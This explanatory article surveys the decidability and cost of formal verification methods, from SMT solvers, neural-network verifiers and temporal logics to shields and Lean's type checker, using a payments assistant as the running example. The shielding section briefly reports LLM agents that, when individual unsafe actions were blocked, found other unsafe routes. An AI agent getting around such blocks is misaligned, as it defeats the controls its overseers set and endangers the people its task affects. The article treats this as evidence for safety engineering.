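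Later work suggests that much of the problem has other causes. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78 per cent of the instability in existing query sets to irrelevant axioms and assertions that the verification tool includes. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues examined 11 unstable queries by hand and found a fixable cause for each. Six came from bugs in Z3, two from unsuitable settings, and three from patterns that did not work as intended. One of the six queries used only bit-level numbers and arrays without quantifiers, a decidable combination. All its variants timed out at 60 seconds before the repair, and all finished in under a second afterwards. Cebeci and colleagues conjecture that most instability in current tools is an engineering problem. Their sample is too small and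 too informally chosen to establish that, but it does show that solver bugs can make queries time out even in a decidable language.

More recent measurements vary widely. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports that all 363 queries of one project in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, were stable, as were 99 per cent of the 1,472 queries in another. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) changed only the order of the assertions in queries from a model checker. They found that Z3 was unstable on 29 per cent of hard queries, chosen because Z3 or cvc5 had timed out on them, and on 8 per cent of a random selection.

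### Giving up arithmetic to keep quantifiers

The effectively propositional fragment of first-order logic (EPR) allows quantifiers but not arithmetic. Its basic form also excludes function symbols and puts every "there exists" before every "for all". To decide an EPR formula, a solver names each individual introduced by a "there exists", then replaces each "for all" with its instances for the named individuals. The result is a propositional formula, and any solution to it is a counterexample with no more individuals than there are names.

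Requirement A is easy to express in EPR. To check whether the policy about finance staff implies it, the solver needs to consider just one person and one payment. EPR cannot express requirement B because B involves a sum.

An extended form of EPR also permits some formulas with "there exists" inside "for all", provided they do not form a cycle. The company may say that every payment has an approver, so each payment requires a person. If it adds that every employee has requested some payment, each of those people requires a payment, which requires a person, and so on, so the list of names may never end.

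Padon, Losa and colleagues (2017), in *Paxos Made EPR*, tested whether a real system could fit within these limits. Paxos is a family of protocols by which computers agree on one value even when some of them fail. Its proofs normally use numbers, sets and majorities, and the team had to re-encode all three. Where the protocol used numbers only to put things in order, they substituted an abstract ordering with four axioms. They treated each set of computers as a single object, with a relation specifying which computers belong to it. For majorities, it was enough to assume that any two share a member, without counting.

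To break the remaining cycles, the user replaces a "there exists" formula in the model and the invariant with a new relation that stands for it. A program generates the code that keeps the relation up to date and checks that the replacement is sound. Padon and colleagues describe this step as the most creative part of the method.

In return, the solver is guaranteed either to prove that every step preserves the invariant or to show a step, involving finitely many computers, that breaks it. Users of richer languages often get a timeout instead. Padon and colleagues used this approach to verify Paxos and five of its variants, including three variants that nobody had formally verified before. Engineers can use the same approach in Ivy, a verification tool built around EPR.

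The guarantee covers only checking an invariant, which people still have to find. Even when EPR formulas describe every step of a system, the system can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide in general whether it is safe. Padon and colleagues verified the protocols' designs, not the code that runs them.

### Checking neural networks

Suppose the payments assistant uses a small neural network to score invoices for fraud, and the company requires a high score for every large invoice from an unknown supplier. A neural network alternates between computing weighted sums and applying a simple function to each sum. In verification work, the most common such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output y for an input x satisfies "x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x < 0 and y = 0", so a ReLU network can be written as one long formula in linear real arithmetic, and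 requirements like the company's are decidable. They are still difficult to check because the number of cases can reach 2ⁿ for n ReLU units.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of neural networks with ReLU units is NP-complete. Their solver, Reluplex, extended a standard method for linear arithmetic so that it could put off deciding whether each ReLU was active or inactive until it needed to. They tested it on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 units each. Checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

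Solvers have improved much since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Like most leading tools, it computes linear bounds on the outputs for a range of inputs at once. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem into cases and computes tighter bounds for each. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

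Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, did so 94 times. One problem is that many solvers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step, so a proof about the exact function may not hold for the deployed network.

The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but most are small. The two vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. In one benchmark, a chatbot must disclose that it is not human when asked. A language model turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units decides whether the question calls for disclosure. The verifier proves that this small network answers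 correctly everywhere in a box that contains several paraphrases of a question. The proof does not cover the language model, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

Whether verification is decidable depends on the kind of network. Isac and colleagues proved that for networks with the smooth functions sigmoid or tanh, verification is decidable exactly if Tarski's problem about exponentials has a positive answer. *Verisig* (2018) shows that the problem becomes decidable for sigmoid networks if a small error is allowed. For transformers, the design behind current language models, *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that with unlimited-precision numbers, it is undecidable whether some input produces a given kind of output. With fixed-width numbers the problem is decidable, but in some cases it is at least as hard as any problem solvable in nondeterministic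 exponential time.

### Languages for stating what a network should do

Most verifiers read requirements in VNN-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the first version of VNN-LIB as part of quantifier-free linear real arithmetic, restricted to a single network. A typical query gives a range for each input, and the verifier checks whether any output can leave its allowed range, or whether another output can exceed the one that should be largest.

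This is just enough for local robustness, the property that small changes to a particular input do not change the network's answer. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, note that VNN-LIB was designed with this property in mind. Local robustness is popular partly because it doesn't require a formula for "this image shows a pedestrian", which nobody can write. It only requires that an image keep its label when each pixel changes slightly. But a robust network can still be wrong. If the fraud network gives a forged invoice a low score, robustness only ensures that very similar forgeries get low scores too.

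People have had to alter the network to express some requirements. In one competition benchmark, the requirement compares outputs with inputs, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. In another, about power grids, the requirement uses sines and cosines, so the designers added layers to the network that compute them.

CAISAR lets users write requirements in a richer language than VNN-LIB, with functions, vectors, quantifiers and several networks, and automatically moves whatever VNN-LIB cannot express into a new, larger network. This lets users, for example, state requirements in ordinary units. A rule for the collision-avoidance networks may include the condition that an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, but the networks take rescaled inputs, so the query normally contains different numbers that a reader cannot easily check. With CAISAR, the verifier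 analyses the conversion too.

The larger network can be much harder to verify. Alberti and colleagues used the verifier PyRAT to check ten properties of the collision-avoidance networks. It settled six when the numbers were rescaled and two when they were in their original units. When they checked whether two networks always give nearly the same output, every verifier timed out. CAISAR also cannot directly handle requirements that alternate "for all" and "there exists", because the verifiers' language has no quantifiers. Vehicle, a similar language by Matthew Daggitt and colleagues, compiles its specifications into verifier queries, and can also export them to a theorem prover or turn them into a training objective.

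*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) brings some of this into the standard itself. It gives the language a precise grammar and meaning, formalised in the proof assistant Agda. Queries can now refer to several networks and to values inside a network. They also specify a number type, and choosing "real" explicitly permits the solver to ignore rounding, which risks an unsound result. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format.

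A query can also declare two copies of the same network, so it can compare two runs, as requirement D does. The company could ask whether two invoices that differ only in the supplier's name can get different fraud scores. It still could not require that every rejected invoice have some correction that would get it accepted, because that puts "there exists" inside "for all".

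## Where do temporal logics stop being decidable?

An SMT solver can show that no single payment breaks the daily cap, but requirement C covers the order of events over a whole run. No payment may precede its approval, and every complaint must eventually get an answer. Temporal logics add words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic so that a formula can describe a run. The basic ones are decidable for systems with finitely many states. Researchers have extended them to cover exact times, data, comparisons between runs and the strategies of several agents, and each extension makes at least one of the five questions undecidable.

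### Requirement C in linear temporal logic

In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed temporal logic for programs such as operating systems, which normally never halt and so have no final result to check. He concentrated on invariance, where a condition holds in every state, and eventuality, where one situation always leads to another, as when a system grants every request. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which developed from this work, describes one infinite run of a program at a time. G p means that p holds now and at every later point, F p means that p holds now or at some later point, and X p means that p holds in the next state. The formula p U q ("p until q") means that q holds now or at some later point, and p holds at every point until then.

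The part of C about complaints is G(complaint → F answer). For a single payment, the other part is (not paid) W approved. W is a weaker "until" that holds even if approval never comes, as long as the payment is never made. Replacing W with U would require someone to approve every payment.

The payment half of C is a safety property and the complaint half is a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety property as one where every violating run has a finite beginning with no continuation that satisfies the property. A liveness property is one where every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. The formula p U q is neither, but it is equivalent to the conjunction of p W q, a safety property, and F q, a liveness property.

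Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P be any set of runs. Let S contain each run whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P, and let L contain the runs in P and the runs outside S. S is a safety property, and the runs in both S and L are exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside S and are therefore in L. In practice, the two parts need different proofs. Engineers prove safety with an invariant, and liveness with a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of complaints ahead in the queue.

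### Checking a four-state system

A small model of how the assistant handles complaints has four states. The assistant may stay in Idle, where there is no complaint, or move to Open when one arrives. From Open it moves either to Answered or to Paying, where it makes a payment while the complaint remains unanswered. Paying leads back to Open, and Answered leads to Idle. A model checker tests G(complaint → F answer) in four steps.

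1. It negates the formula. The negation describes a violation, in which some complaint never gets an answer.
2. It turns the negation into an automaton that reads a run state by state. This automaton starts in a condition called Watching and may stay there whatever it reads. When it reads Open, it may switch to Waiting. It can stay in Waiting until it reads Answered, at which point it has no move. It accepts a run if it can stay in Waiting forever.
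3. It combines the model and the automaton into one graph, whose nodes are pairs such as (Open, Waiting). Six pairs are reachable here.
4. It looks for a reachable loop that passes through Waiting.

Such a loop runs from (Open, Waiting) to (Paying, Waiting) and back. In it, the assistant keeps making payments and never answers, which violates the requirement. If the company changes the model so that Paying leads only to Answered, the loop disappears and the requirement holds.

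The company could also keep the model and assume that the assistant never puts off answering forever. This assumption excludes the loop from the possible runs, but the proof then holds only if the deployed system satisfies it. Pnueli makes an assumption of this kind, called fairness, about how a computer shares time between programs.

Pnueli proved that a program can decide whether any given finite-state system satisfies any given formula of his logic. For LTL, the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of states and exponentially with the length of the formula, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether a formula is consistent, or whether one formula implies another, is also PSPACE-complete. Formulas are usually short, so the number of states is the bigger obstacle. A model with 30 yes-or-no variables can have over a billion states.

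A second basic logic, computation tree logic (CTL), describes the choices open at each state. In CTL the company can require that, from every reachable state, some continuation leads to a state where the assistant has stopped, so that shutdown always remains possible. LTL cannot express this because its formulas concern one run at a time, though CTL cannot express that the assistant eventually becomes idle for good. Verification is easier in CTL than in LTL, since it takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. Checking consistency is harder in CTL, where the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

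*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that these logics are also the usual choice for agents built on large language models (LLMs). It defines the safety of an agent's plan as a temporal formula over a finite run, because a plan is a finite list of actions. "Eventually" then means "before the plan ends", so a complaint still open at the end can be detected as a violation.

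### Systems with infinitely many states

Suppose the model keeps two counts with no upper limit, one of open complaints and one of unpaid invoices. Its rules can add one to a count, subtract one, or test whether a count is zero. Marvin Minsky proved that a machine with two such counters can simulate any Turing machine, because a whole number can encode everything on the Turing machine's tape. Deciding whether the model ever reaches a state marked "halted" is then the halting problem. The formula G(not halted), which means that the model never reaches that state, is about as simple as a temporal formula can be, but verifying it is undecidable.

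Searching the reachable states will still find any violation of a safety property, but not a violation of the complaint half of C. To get a definite answer, the company can limit the counts, or somebody can supply an invariant for a program to check.

### Deadlines

Companies usually want complaints answered by a deadline. Metric temporal logic (MTL) can express this by attaching time intervals to the operators. For example, G(complaint → F[0,5] answer) requires every complaint to be answered within five days. The deadline makes this a safety property, because a violation is evident once five days pass without an answer. In *Revisiting MITL to Fix Decision Procedures*, Roohi and Viswanathan (2019) give a typical MTL requirement: a response within 5 units of time or, failing that, an error signal within the next 0.1.

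MTL can also require that a bank confirm each payment exactly one hour after it goes out. If time is continuous, such exact timing makes both consistency and verification undecidable. As Ouaknine and Worrell explain in *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words*, this is because any number of events fits into one hour of continuous time, so the events of an hour can encode the whole tape of a Turing machine. A formula can then require each symbol to reappear exactly one hour later, except where the machine changes it, so a run that satisfies the formula records the machine's computation.

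Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is metric temporal logic (MTL) without intervals that consist of a single point. It can express a requirement that confirmation arrive between 59 and 61 minutes after payment, but not at exactly 60. This restriction makes consistency and verification decidable. Both are EXPSPACE-complete, so they may need an exponential amount of memory. MTL itself has the same complexity if time advances in whole units, such as seconds.

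For about twenty years the standard decision procedures for MITL were wrong because they relied on a faulty definition of an operator meant to be the negation of "until". Roohi and Viswanathan describe a run in which p holds up to and including some moment, and q holds only after it. Under the accepted definition, both "p until q" and its supposed negation are false in this run. They corrected the definition, confirmed the EXPSPACE result, and checked many of their proofs in the proof assistant PVS.

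Ouaknine and Worrell found an error in the other direction, the claim in several publications that exact timing always makes a logic undecidable. The claim is true if a run records the state at every instant, but not if it records only events and their times. In the second case, a formula can require every symbol to reappear an hour later, but it cannot exclude extra symbols that were absent an hour earlier, so it can describe only machines that make copying errors. Consistency and verification are decidable over finite runs. Over infinite runs, verification is decidable for a safety fragment that includes exact deadlines. However, the worst-case time for checking consistency grows faster than any tower of exponentials.

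### Rules about every payment

LTL has no quantifiers, so the company would have to repeat C for each payment and each complaint. First-order temporal logic can cover them all at once, for example with "for all x, (not paid(x)) W approved(x)". If the system model has at most ten payments, this formula only abbreviates a longer LTL formula, and verification stays decidable.

Without such a limit, consistency and implication are harder to check than in ordinary first-order logic, where a program can at least list every valid formula. For example, consider three statements about a ledger with a fixed set of payments: at first no payment has an audit mark, at each step at most one payment gains a mark, and at some step every payment has one. All three can hold only if the ledger is finite. So for any first-order formula φ, the formula "if these statements hold, then φ" is valid exactly when φ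 is true in every finite interpretation. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list the formulas that are true in every finite interpretation, so no program can list the valid formulas of first-order temporal logic either.

In 2000 Ian Hodkinson, Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev found a useful decidable fragment of first-order temporal logic. In it, each temporal operator can apply only to a statement about at most one unspecified individual, and the first-order part is also restricted, for instance to one-place predicates without equality. C fits, because each half follows one payment or one complaint through time. A rule that nobody may approve a payment they requested earlier does not fit, because it has to follow a person and a payment together.

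### Requirement D and the comparison of runs

D says that messages to outsiders do not depend on the payroll file. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which puts quantifiers over runs in front of an LTL formula. Let "out" stand for the assistant's messages to outsiders and "in" for everything it receives except the payroll file. Then D becomes:

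for all runs 1 and 2: (out₁ = out₂) W (in₁ ≠ in₂)

In any two runs, the messages match at least until the other inputs differ. The formula does not mention the payroll file, so the two runs may have different payroll files.

A program can verify D on a finite system by running two copies of the system side by side and checking an ordinary LTL formula on the pair. Suppose the assistant thanks every supplier but adds "busy month" when the payroll file contains bonuses. If both copies receive the same invoices but only one receives a payroll file with bonuses, they send different messages, and the checker reports a violation. A system with n states has n² pairs of states, which is usually manageable.

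D may be too strict in practice, because the bank needs to know whether payroll has been run. Clarkson and colleagues deal with a similar case, a password checker that has to reveal whether a password is correct. Like them, the company could add a condition to the right of W that also lets messages differ once the runs differ on whether payroll has been run.

Randomness is a bigger problem, since a language model can give different replies to the same input, and D as written would then fail even if nothing leaks. A weaker requirement, generalised noninterference, is that for all runs 1 and 2 there is a run 3 with the messages and other inputs of run 1 and the payroll file of run 2, so every message that can occur with one payroll file can occur with any other. This ignores probabilities, so an assistant that writes "busy month" nine times in ten when there are bonuses, and one time in ten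 otherwise, would pass. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) addresses this with a small programming language for LLM agents and a probabilistic form of noninterference, proved in Lean. The theorem covers every agent written in the language, so nobody has to run a decision procedure on each one. It does not cover what an outsider might learn from whether the agent ever finishes.

Verifying a finite system against any HyperLTL formula is decidable, but the computation required rises steeply each time the formula switches between "for all" and "there exists". In *Deciding Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016) showed that checking consistency is PSPACE-complete for formulas with only one kind of quantifier, as it is for LTL. It is EXPSPACE-complete if every "there exists" comes before every "for all", and undecidable if "there exists" may follow "for all".

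D uses only "for all", so its consistency is decidable, but checking it reveals little. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) points out that a single run is enough to satisfy any consistent formula in a class that includes D. An assistant with only one possible run satisfies D because there is nothing to compare. The company could also require that at least two runs have different payroll files, and consistency would still be decidable. But it would probably want to require that for every run there is another with the same invoices and a different payroll file. That puts "there exists" after "for all", and no general procedure can decide the consistency of formulas with that pattern.

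*HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL∗ is Even Harder* (Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues, 2023) proves that no program can list all the consistent HyperLTL formulas, or all the inconsistent ones. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) presents FOLHyper, a tool that partly gets around this by translating HyperLTL into first-order logic. If the part after the quantifiers is a safety property, as in generalised noninterference, the translation is consistent exactly when the original is. A complete search will then eventually find a first-order proof of any contradiction, but it may run forever if there is no contradiction. For other formulas, such as those that include the complaint half of C, the translation needs whole-number arithmetic, and current solvers often fail on the result.

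### Agents who see different things

The company may also require that its auditors be able to stop any suspicious payment, whatever the assistant and the suppliers do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express that a group of agents has a strategy to achieve an outcome. If every agent sees the complete state, verifying a finite system takes only polynomial time.

Real auditors see only part of the state and remember what they saw earlier. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that verification is undecidable with such agents by using them to simulate Turing machines. The system has finitely many states, but there is no limit to how much the agents may have to remember.

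The problem becomes decidable again if the agents have no memory, or if their observations form a hierarchy, as Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL∗ with imperfect information and perfect recall*. In a hierarchy, each agent sees everything that the agent below it sees. The company would meet this condition if its auditors saw everything the approvers see, but not if each group had records that the other lacked.

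### Building a system from its requirements

Synthesis of a system that meets an LTL specification however its environment behaves is decidable but can take doubly exponential time. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) uses GR(1), a fragment of LTL for which synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, the system meets its guarantees". The assumptions and guarantees may each contain starting conditions, rules about single steps, and conditions that must hold infinitely often.

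The complaint half of C fits into GR(1) if we add a flag that the system raises when a complaint arrives and lowers once no complaint is waiting. The specification then requires the flag to be down infinitely often. Assumptions can also make a specification achievable when no system could otherwise meet it. For example, if the company assumes that requests never exceed the daily cap, an assistant can keep to the cap and still make every requested payment the same day.

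Synthesis is undecidable for most systems with several components. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved this in 1990 for two components that each receive inputs hidden from the other. Requirements like D can cause the same difficulty within a single system. If one output may depend only on the first input, and another only on the second, the system has to behave like two components that each lack access to the other's input.

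### Shields for learned controllers

A program can synthesise a small component, called a shield, that restricts what a learned agent does, although nobody can yet synthesise a capable AI agent from a specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced this idea for agents that learn by trial and error. The shield requires the specification and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings, but no analysis of the agent itself, which may be a large neural network.

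*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that computes a shield from a finite model in which actions have uncertain results. For each action in each state, the tool computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. An action is acceptable if this probability is below a threshold, such as 5 per cent over the next 15 steps. The shield either offers the agent only acceptable actions or replaces an unacceptable choice. If no action is acceptable, it allows the least risky one.

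A shield that limits the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose waiting is always safe and a shortcut has a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The shield would allow the shortcut every time, and an agent that took it twenty times would have a 64 per cent chance of disaster. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield that bounds the probability of violating an LTL formula over the agent's whole behaviour, even when the model gives only a range for each probability. This shield permits exactly those ways of behaving that stay within the bound.

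A shield also depends on its assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues tested this on a simulated mine pump that must run when water is high and stay off when there is methane. The specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. A fixed shield met both guarantees throughout training, but it failed in every test once the researchers broke the assumption. Their adaptive shield detected the broken assumption, rewrote the specification, and succeeded in every test with nearly the same reward.

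This success holds only for the rewritten specification, which no longer requires pumping when there is methane. That change is sensible for a mine, but a payments company would not want a program to relax its daily cap in the same way. The shield also leaves liveness to the agent. It blocks actions that would make it impossible to answer a complaint, but it does not make the agent answer.

Pranger and Könighofer say that shielding has rarely been used, partly because building the model takes considerable effort and expertise. The shield calculation can also become too large. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) addresses this by splitting the model into parts and computing their shields in parallel.

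For LLM agents that use many tools, people more often block individual actions without modelling the whole task. Dantas and colleagues report one study in which such blocking stopped 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. The study covered only one kind of agent, and in their survey Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the evidence in the field as very low. They found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an LLM agent's whole task.

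## What does dependent type theory trade for its expressive power?

Temporal logic needs a separate extension for each new subject, such as data or the comparison of runs, whereas dependent type theory covers them all in one language. It has no procedure for deciding whether a statement is true, but a computer can check a proof that somebody supplies. In ordinary programming, types are labels such as "whole number" or "text" that a compiler uses to catch mistakes. A dependent type can also mention values, as in "a whole number no larger than the cap", which allows types to state theorems. The proof assistants Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda use versions of the theory.

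### A payment function that returns a proof

Here is requirement B, the daily cap, for a single payment in Lean:

```lean
-- total: what the recipient has already received today
-- ok:    a proof that this total is within the cap
def pay (total cap request : Nat) (ok : total ≤ cap) :
    { p : Nat // total + p ≤ cap } :=  -- returns an amount p and a proof that it fits
  if h : total + request ≤ cap
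  then ⟨request, h⟩                    -- the request fits, and h proves it
  else ⟨0, ok⟩                         -- pay nothing, and ok proves that this fits
```

Nat is the type of whole numbers from zero upwards. The function returns an amount and a proof that the new total does not exceed the cap. If the programmer forgot the test and returned the request with ok, Lean would reject the function, because ok is not a proof about the request. Once Lean accepts the definition, B holds for every input. The type does not guarantee that the function is useful, since a function that always pays nothing has the same type.

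The example relies on the principle of propositions as types, which identifies a statement with the type of its proofs. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair of proofs, and a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "for all x, P(x)" is a function that returns a proof of P(x) for each x. A proof of "there exists x with P(x)" is a pair containing a particular x and a proof of P(x). A false statement is a type with no members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016) describes the resulting types as rich enough to express practically any property of a program.

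De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, gives a small example in *Lean*. A number n is odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, the user supplies a value for k. Lean accepts k = 1 and rejects k = 2.

### Checking a proof and finding one

Checking a proof means deciding whether a given term has a given type. Finding a proof means producing a term of a given type, and no program can decide in general whether such a term exists. Every first-order formula can be written as a type, so a program that decided this would also decide first-order validity, which no program can do.

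People can search for proofs by any method. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out, bugs in the search do not matter if a small proof checker examines the result.

Proof checking is decidable only if the proof contains enough information. Lennon-Bertrand and Krishnaswami (2023) cite a result by Gilles Dowek that type checking is undecidable if terms carry no annotations. Rocq and Lean therefore record the type of every function's argument, while Agda restricts the form of the terms it checks.

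The checker also has to recognise when two types are the same. The last line of pay requires a proof of total + 0 ≤ cap, but ok proves total ≤ cap. Lean accepts ok because it can compute total + 0 and get total. Expressions that a checker can identify by computation are called definitionally equal. According to *Elements of Differential Geometry in Lean* (2021), n + 0 = n holds by definition in Lean, but 0 + n = n needs a proof. The difference arises because Lean defines addition by working through the second number. If the type of pay had used p + total ≤ cap, Lean would have rejected the last line.

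The usual way to test definitional equality is to simplify both expressions by computation as far as possible and compare the results, called "normal forms". *An Implementation of Homotopy Type Theory in Isabelle/Pure* (2019) notes that every term in Per Martin-Löf's 1973 type theory has a normal form, which makes definitional equality, type checking and type inference decidable for well-typed terms.

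### Restrictions that protect the checker

Martin-Löf's first version of his type theory, from 1971, included a type of all types, which was a member of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Type Theory* traces this to three ideas: a type is the range of things a statement can be about, statements may quantify over all propositions, and propositions are types. The first two require a type of all propositions, and the third makes it the type of all types.

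Jean-Yves Girard showed that a theory with a type of all types is contradictory. As Carneiro (2024) explains in *Lean4Lean*, every type then has a member, so every proposition is provable. The payments company could therefore prove that any function respects the cap, even one that exceeds it. Martin-Löf (1972), in *An Intuitionistic Theory of Types*, thanked Girard for the paradox and dropped the type of all types. The change was so drastic, he wrote, that his theory no longer contained the older simple type theory.

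Martin-Löf gave up quantifying over all propositions. Later versions of his theory replace the single type of all types with a sequence of universes, each a member of the next. Rocq and Lean also have universes, but they weaken the identification of propositions with types by putting propositions in a universe of their own, called Prop. A statement in Prop can quantify over everything, including all propositions, and still belong to Prop.

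A second restriction is that programs must terminate. Otherwise a programmer could prove a false statement by defining the proof as a function that calls itself. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it terminates, so Lean accepts the recursive definitions that it can automatically show will terminate and requires the user to prove termination for the others. Vergo (2025) asked about this in *Can we prove the Lean type checker is undecidable in lean?*, and Carneiro replied that termination is easy to check once the user has supplied the proof, because Lean no longer has to search for one.

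Programmers can also mark a function as "partial" and skip the proof. Lean's language reference explains that the proof checker does not examine the function's body and requires only that its result type have a member. A false statement has no members, so nobody can use a partial function to prove one. Lean also rejects some data type definitions, such as a type T with a separate member for every yes-or-no function on T. No such type can exist, because Cantor's theorem shows that there are always more of these functions than members of T.

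The third restriction concerns equality. In extensional type theory, any proof that two things are equal also makes them definitionally equal. This is closer to ordinary mathematics, where people substitute equals for equals without comment, and it implies that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. But the checker may then have to find proofs itself. Suppose one function always returns 0, and another takes a number n and returns 0 if a certain Turing machine is still running after n steps, and 1 if it has stopped. The functions agree on every input exactly when the machine never stops, so a checker would have to solve the halting problem to compare such functions.

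Intensional type theory does not turn proved equalities into definitional ones. nLab's *intensional type theory* states that of Martin-Löf's two versions, only the intensional one has decidable type checking, and Rocq, Agda and Lean all follow the intensional one. If a type records how many payments a log contains, a log of 0 + n payments therefore has a different type from a log of n payments, and the user has to convert one into the other. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (2025) reports that Lean users try to choose definitions that avoid such conversions.

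### Why Lean's type checking is undecidable

Two payments of 500 may carry different proofs that they are within the cap. Lean treats them as the same payment because any two proofs of the same proposition are definitionally equal in Lean, a rule called proof irrelevance. Without this rule, users would have to convert explicitly between such payments. Gilbert, Cockx and colleagues (2019) warned in *Definitional Proof-Irrelevance without K* that a naive version of the rule can make type checking undecidable, and Lean's version does make it undecidable.

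Carneiro's argument starts from a Turing machine M and a function f, where f(n) returns f(n + 1) if M is still running after n steps and 0 otherwise. Lean accepts such a recursion only with a proof that it ends. Here it would be enough to prove that counting upwards from n eventually stops. That statement is false, but a function can still take a proof of it as an assumption.

The checker unfolds this kind of recursion by removing one layer of the termination proof at each step. An assumed proof has no visible layers, so it would normally stop the computation. Under proof irrelevance, though, the assumed proof equals one with another layer, and the checker can repeat this replacement without limit. It can therefore compute f(0) by following M, and this computation yields 0 if M halts and never finishes otherwise. A program that could always tell whether f(0) and 0 are definitionally equal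 would solve the halting problem.

Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a term that never reaches a normal form even without the false assumption, and Carneiro gives a short Lean version that can make the equality test loop forever.

Lean tests for a weaker relation than the one its theory defines, and it limits the computation. It may therefore reject a correct proof, but this does not make it accept a wrong one. Carneiro wrote a second checker for Lean, also called Lean4Lean, which stops after 1,000 nested calls of the kind that might not end. That limit was enough to check all of Mathlib, but Mathlib is a favourable sample because it contains only proofs that Lean had already accepted.

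Users' experience is consistent with this. Kupiainen (2019) asked in *The axiomatic details of Lean* whether Lean might fail to check some proofs. The mathematician Floris van Doorn answered that this was "incredibly rare", that he had never seen it happen, and that a user can always help the checker by adding detail to the proof. Chris Hughes replied that it happened quite a lot with one construct, the kind of recursion that f uses.

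*Definitional Proof Irrelevance Made Accessible* (Felicissimo, Leray and colleagues, 2026) is more critical. Lean's equality test is not transitive, so it can accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c, and a small change in its heuristics can break a proof it used to accept. SMT users face the same instability. Lean now hides termination proofs from the checker by default, which makes endless computations less likely.

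Rocq and Agda keep type checking decidable by forbidding recursion on proof-irrelevant termination proofs. Felicissimo and colleagues propose a compromise with two linked theories, which they have implemented in Rocq. In the first, type checking is decidable, but each unfolding of a recursion needs an explicit proof step. In the second, recursions unfold automatically, but the type checker may run forever. Felicissimo and colleagues show that every proof of a proposition in the second theory can be translated into the first, so a user can switch to the second theory to prove a proposition.

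### Refinement types, F* and simple type theory

Some languages let programmers state conditions in types without writing most of the proofs by hand. Patrick Rondon, Ming Kawaguchi and Ranjit Jhala introduced Liquid Types in 2008. These are refinement types, each an ordinary type with a condition on its values, and the conditions must stay within a decidable SMT fragment. For `pay`, the checker would use an SMT solver to check whether total ≤ cap implies total + 0 ≤ cap, and whether the successful test implies that the request fits. Both implications use linear arithmetic without quantifiers, so the solver can always decide them and the programmer writes no proof. A variable exchange rate would take the condition outside the fragment. Requirement D does not fit either, because it compares two runs and a refinement describes one value.

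F*, a language from Microsoft Research and Inria, allows almost any condition and sends the resulting formulas to Z3. If Z3 fails, the programmer can add intermediate lemmas or write the proof by hand. F*'s types are more expressive than Liquid Types, but users face timeouts and instability.

Lean requires a complete proof of everything, though tools can write much of it. De Moura describes one such tool, grind, a Lean command that uses the methods of SMT solvers, such as linear arithmetic and pattern-based instantiation. Unlike F*, which relies on Z3's answer, Lean requires grind to produce an ordinary proof, which the proof checker then checks.

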